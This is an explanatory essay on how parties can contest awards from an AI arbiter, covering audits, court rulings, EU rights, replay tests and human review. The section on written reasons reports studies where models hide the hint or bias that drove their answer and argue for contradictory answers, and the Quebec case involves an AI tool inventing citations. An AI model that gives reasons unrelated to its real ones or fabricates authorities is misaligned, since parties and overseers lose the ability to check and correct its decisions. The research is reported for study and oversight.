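Audits that deter an operator from cheating mostly benefit future clients, so no single client has much reason to pay for them. A small charge on every case would spread the cost. If an audit costs $400, checking 25 of 500 cases a year costs $10,000, or $20 per case. The operator can collect the charge but should not choose the auditor, because the auditor would then depend on the operator for repeat business, much as the operator depends on the builder.

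*Combatting Fraud in Artificial Currency Based Government Benefits Programs* (2024) models a program in which some people misreport their circumstances to get larger benefits. It finds that, under a mild condition on the size of the fine, an audit scheme costs no more in total than the overpayments that would occur without it. The budget covers enough auditors to carry out the threatened audits, including those that become unnecessary because the threat deters cheating. The result concerns cheating by recipients, and an operator that also keeps the records may be harder to catch.

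Larger penalties can replace some audits. In the builder's case, halving the audit rate would save $5,000 a year but raise the necessary penalty from $38,000 to $78,000. A small operator that could not afford a deposit that large would have to accept more frequent audits.

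## The power to contest a decision

Audits and penalties may keep the operator honest across hundreds of cases, but a client who has lost $40,000 wants their own case reviewed. A decision is contestable if the party it binds has the practical power to challenge it and get it changed if it was wrong.

Transparency and explanation do not guarantee that a client can contest a decision. The client might read a clear award and see that it rests on the wrong invoice, but have nobody to report the error to. A right of appeal does not guarantee it either, because a client who has never seen the prompt, the log or the builder's last submission can only tell the reviewer that the result seems unfair.

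### What a contest needs

In the builder's dispute, the client would need six things.

1. Notice that software made or drafted the decision, and of the deadline for objecting.
2. The record, including what the builder submitted and the text the model actually received.
3. Reasons specific enough to be wrong. "The plumber's gutter caused the leak" is a claim the client can attack, while "on balance the builder's account is more persuasive" is not.
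4. A way to test those reasons, such as a rerun of the case.
5. A reviewer who does not depend on the operator for work.
6. A remedy that fits the fault. If the operator used the wrong seed, a run with the right one cures the problem. If the model leans towards builders, another run would repeat the fault, so someone else has to decide the case.

### Scores that nobody could recalculate

The Houston school district used to rate teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which compared their pupils' test results with a statistical prediction. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with secret software, and teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores from the information available, and the district had never verified them. Federal judge Stephen Smith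 let the union's due process claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct.

The teachers received notice and a score, but they could not check the score and had no remedy if it was wrong. The district said it would not recalculate one teacher's score, because that meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district and might change other teachers' scores. (An arbiter that decides each case separately can rerun one without changing the others.) Smith did not order SAS to reveal its software. He reasoned that if a public body cannot use a secret formula without denying people due process, it should stop using the formula, and the company can keep its secret. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that remained unverifiable.

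A year earlier, in *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court had accepted the use of a risk score whose maker would not reveal how it weighed the information behind it. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after referring to COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The Supreme Court held that Loomis could check the questionnaire answers and public records used for the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. For future cases, it required written warnings, including that the weighting was secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies questioned whether it overstated the risk posed by minority offenders.

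Loomis could have found a wrong conviction date by checking the inputs, but not a wrong weight. A judge who reads the warnings learns to be careful with the score, but not how far to discount it. Similarly, a warning that "this arbiter may favour contractors" would not help a homeowner show that the arbiter had favoured the contractor in their case.

### An award that cited cases that did not exist

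The Canadian ruling on overreliance on AI came from a successful challenge to an arbitrator's decision. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court considered a care provider's claim for about C$1.2 million from a public health authority. Their agreement required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days, but the notice came almost three years after the authority refused to pay. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as late.

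The losing side could not ask the court whether Jeanniot was right, because Quebec courts may set an award aside only on a short list of grounds. Even a decision that is "surprising, or even legally tenuous" stands. The care provider and its trade association argued instead that he had not followed the agreed procedure, because AI appeared to have written the award. They had looked up the one article, three court decisions and one arbitral award that it cited. Nobody could find the article. The references for the court decisions led to unrelated cases, and a legal information service confirmed that the arbitral award did not exist.

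The health authority objected that only an expert could prove that Jeanniot had used AI. Justice Martin Sheehan disagreed, because a civil claimant only has to prove a fact on the balance of probabilities, and the parties had already shown that the decisions were fictitious. He annulled the award after concluding that Jeanniot had delegated his authority, and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

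Sheehan reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own judgment. He also treated writing reasons as a safeguard, since people often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. Arbitrators may still use AI much as they use research assistants. An award with a stray false reference might stand, but every authority that supported the reasoning in this award was false.

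The false citations may not show that Jeanniot delegated his decision to AI. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that he told a trade journal he wrote the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and did not check them. If so, the AI added citations to a decision he had already made. The care provider may also lose again. Sheehan noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a 120-day notice requirement against a building contractor, so a new arbitrator could cite that real case and reach the same result.

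A client who agreed to a software arbiter could not use this ruling to complain that software decided the case. But an operator that ran a different model or seed from the one in the contract would also have departed from the agreed procedure. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the Quebec provision closely follows the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, and a United Nations model law that many countries have adopted. Courts applying those texts usually look for a serious defect or one that affected the outcome. A client could meet that standard much more easily with a rerun in which the agreed seed produces a win for them than with a missing log entry.

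A party who can check a decision may also be expected to check it. Mayer Brown explains that under English law, a party who takes part in an arbitration without objecting loses the right to challenge the award over a fault that reasonable diligence would have revealed. The firm warns that a party who fails to spot an opponent's invented citation during the arbitration may lose that right, because looking up a citation takes minutes. An operator might argue that the same applies to a client who could have compared two hashes on a phone. The contract could state that the time for objecting starts only when the client has the complete record, though a court might not let the contract extend a deadline set by law.

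The customer in *LaPaglia v. Valve*, who accused an arbitrator of relying on ChatGPT, had both good and bad evidence. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that the petition listed factual assertions in the award that were not in the record, including references to the gaming company Roblox. Anyone with the case file can check this. The bad evidence appears in a passage reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), in which a law clerk asks ChatGPT whether a person or an AI wrote the paragraph about Roblox and gets an answer pointing to AI.

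An AI-text detector's result proves little. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew a detector that flagged 26 percent of AI-written texts and 9 percent of human-written ones, so a positive result multiplied the odds of AI authorship by only about three. Newer detectors are more accurate, but knowing who wrote the text of a decision doesn't establish who decided the case.

The court did not consider any of this evidence. Bloomberg Government reports that the petition raised no question of federal law and involved less than the $75,000 that federal courts require in such cases. A $40,000 building dispute would also fall below that amount, so the client would have to try a state court. Experts told Law360 for its *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) that AI is leading to more challenges to awards, so more people may soon run into these limits.

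### European rights to contest and to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

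These rights belong to individuals, so the homeowner has them and the builder's company does not. An operator might try to avoid the word "solely" by having a person sign every award, but European regulators say a token signature doesn't count. The EU Court of Justice went further in the *SCHUFA* case (2023), holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A court might say the same of a draft award that human arbitrators nearly always sign, but that would extend the ruling. Article 22 also does not require the human who intervenes to be independent of the operator.

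In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the Court of Justice explained what people are entitled to know. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. She won a ruling that the credit agency owed her meaningful information about the logic involved, but the Vienna enforcement authority declined to enforce it.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every computing step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests in that case. National law may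 not replace this weighing with a rule that always protects the secret.

The ruling helps a client whose operator calls its prompt confidential, because a judge can read the prompt in private and decide how much the client should see. But the customer in Vienna had to go to court over a €10 contract to enforce a right she had already won. Even then, she would get only an explanation, not a phone.

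Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with AI's help, even when a human makes the final decision, but not a right to have the decision changed. As reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, it applies to decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include AI for alternative dispute resolution. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain from the organisation using the system a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

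It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The EU AI Act's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* sets a general date of 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions it lists. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the rules that classify systems as high-risk are an exception, and for Annex III systems they start on 2 December 2027. An operator could argue that no arbiter is legally high-risk until then, so the right does not yet apply. The client could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against assuming that the EU postponed everything, which supports the client's reading but does not settle the question. Until a court rules, the client cannot count on Article 86 before December 2027.

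### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

A language-model arbiter can always produce an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led to the verdict, and plausible if readers find it convincing. If the model names the winner first and gives reasons afterwards, those reasons cannot have caused the verdict. If it reasons first, the text influences the verdict, but so may factors the text omits.

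Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer C. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Claude's explanations were longer on average when they left out the hint than when they mentioned it, so the length of an award does not show that an AI arbiter has disclosed its reasons.

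Models can also justify incompatible answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent argument each time. This happened on 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

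A study of hiring is closer to the client's worry. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that realistic details about an employer led models to favour some candidates by race and sex, with gaps of up to 12 percent in interview rates. This bias did not show in the models' stated reasons.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in August 2025 that such findings exaggerate the problem. When a hint was complicated enough that a model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning nearly always revealed it. So a long calculation of repair costs probably does reflect how the model reached its figure. But a model can be inclined to believe contractors without working anything out, so its reasoning may not reveal that bias, which is the kind of influence the client most needs to find. Newer models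 have since replaced those used in all these experiments, and the rates may have changed. The experiments also studied the models' working notes, while an award is a finished text written to persuade.

Human reasons can mislead in the same way. If Jeanniot's account is true, the authorities that seemed to support his award played no part in his decision. Reasons are still worth demanding, because the client can challenge a factual error or a bad argument even if it didn't influence the arbiter. A reviewer checking only whether the award is correct can judge the reasons on their merits. But the reasons are poor evidence of what caused the verdict, which is what someone who suspects bias needs to know.

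### Replaying the case with one fact changed

A replay gives evidence of causes without relying on the model's account of itself. The tester changes one fact in the file, runs the same model again many times, and compares how often the builder wins:

effect of a fact = P(builder wins | original file) − P(builder wins | file with that fact changed).

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a related kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), in which people are told the smallest change that would have altered the result. The Court of Justice later suggested something similar. The party-swap test is a replay that changes only names.

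Suppose the model rules for the builder, and its stated reason is that the plumber's gutter caused the leak. The tester rewrites the surveyor's report to rule out the gutter. If the builder still wins just as often, the gutter probably did not decide the case. Alternatively, the model may have had two sufficient grounds, for instance because the client also missed a deadline for reporting defects. Changing either ground alone would then have no effect, so the tester has to change them separately and together.

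Chance can also hide an effect. If the change raises the client's chance of winning from 20 to 40 percent, the tester needs about 80 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. At a few dollars per million tokens, 160 runs of a 16,000-token case would cost around $10. The edited file must also be consistent. If the new surveyor's report finds that the gutter was not at fault but the plumber still admits fault in an old email, the model may react to the contradiction.

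Replaying a decision without a particular fact can show that the fact mattered, but whether it should have mattered depends on the contract. If deleting a party's photographs doesn't change the decision, the model may have ignored them, or it may have read them correctly and they showed nothing relevant.

If the weights are secret, the contract should give each side a fixed number of replays, with evidence that the committed model produced the answers.

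### Who can do the checking

Few homeowners could design a replay or verify a proof of inference, so most would still have to trust other people or software to do it.

| Check | Who can do it | Whom the client still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the summary with the client's own letter and photographs | The client | Nobody else |
| Look up the cases the award cites | The client, with a legal database | The database's publisher |
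| Compare hashes or verify a proof | A program on an ordinary computer | Whoever wrote the program |
| Replay the case with facts changed | An expert with suitable hardware | The expert |
| Look for errors in the legal reasoning | A lawyer or the client's own AI agent | The lawyer, or the agent's maker |

Moving trust from the operator to a checker helps the client. The client has to accept the operator set by the contract, but can choose the checker, replace one who performs badly, or hire two. Checks with a definite answer require the least trust because anyone can repeat them, which is why it was easy to prove that the citations in Quebec were invented.

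An AI agent is the cheapest way to examine legal reasoning, but it may miss the same errors as the arbiter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of benchmark results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. An agent built on the arbiter's own model would be an especially poor choice because it would tend to find the same arguments persuasive. The client should use a model from a different developer and ask it to identify specific errors the client can verify, such as a misquoted clause, rather than to judge whether the award seems fair.

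Organisations can bring challenges that an individual could not. A union paid for the case in Houston, and a trade association helped bring the one in Quebec. A homeowners' group could similarly keep an expert on call and build up experience with one arbiter, which would reduce the advantage the builder gains from using it often.

### Human review and its errors

Many contracts and laws rely on a human reviewer as the final safeguard. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, can greatly weaken that safeguard. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced,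 accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

Training does not remove the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had each received 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Those given some deliberately wrong advice by a language model scored 14 percentage points lower in diagnosis than those whose advice was all correct. These studies are medical, and the size of the effect may differ for an arbitrator, who has more time and hears from two opposing sides, but neither experience nor a warning seems to be enough to prevent it.

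Reviewers can resist the AI's influence by deciding before they see its answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional view first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so they lost some good advice along with the bad. That loss is acceptable in an appeal, because the client is asking for a second opinion.

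Humans also make mistakes. The judges in Posner and Saran's car-accident experiment followed the law far less reliably than the model did. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that Kentucky judges overrode recommendations for lenient bail more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. An operator could make its results worse by giving every losing party a new hearing before a less accurate human.

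Suppose the arbiter is wrong in 10 percent of cases and a human reviewer in 15 percent. If the reviewer's view always prevails, the error rate rises to 15 percent. Suppose a second, equally accurate reviewer breaks the tie whenever the first disagrees with the arbiter, and all three make their mistakes independently. The error rate then falls to about 5 percent, and the second reviewer is needed in 22 percent of cases. Much of this gain disappears if a reviewer starts from the arbiter's draft, because their mistakes are then no longer independent. Reviewers should therefore read the parties' papers before they see the award, and someone should also test them for bias.

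The contract must provide for such a review, because a court like Quebec's will not reconsider the merits. Since 2013, the American Arbitration Association has had optional appeal rules that let parties agree in advance that a panel may correct serious errors of law and clear errors of fact. A standard building contract could adopt similar rules and have a third party hold the $40,000 until the appeal ends.

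Even a good reviewer can correct only the decisions that people contest. KFF, a health policy organisation, found that patients and doctors appealed about 12 percent of private Medicare insurers' refusals to approve treatment in 2023, and that the insurers reversed more than 80 percent of the refusals they reconsidered. People probably appealed the strongest cases, so the other refusals may have been sounder. Suppose an arbiter gets 50 decisions wrong and the wronged parties contest 12 percent of them, or six. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of contested errors would correct about five, and a perfect reviewer would correct all six. If the wronged parties contested half of the errors, the first reviewer would correct 20.
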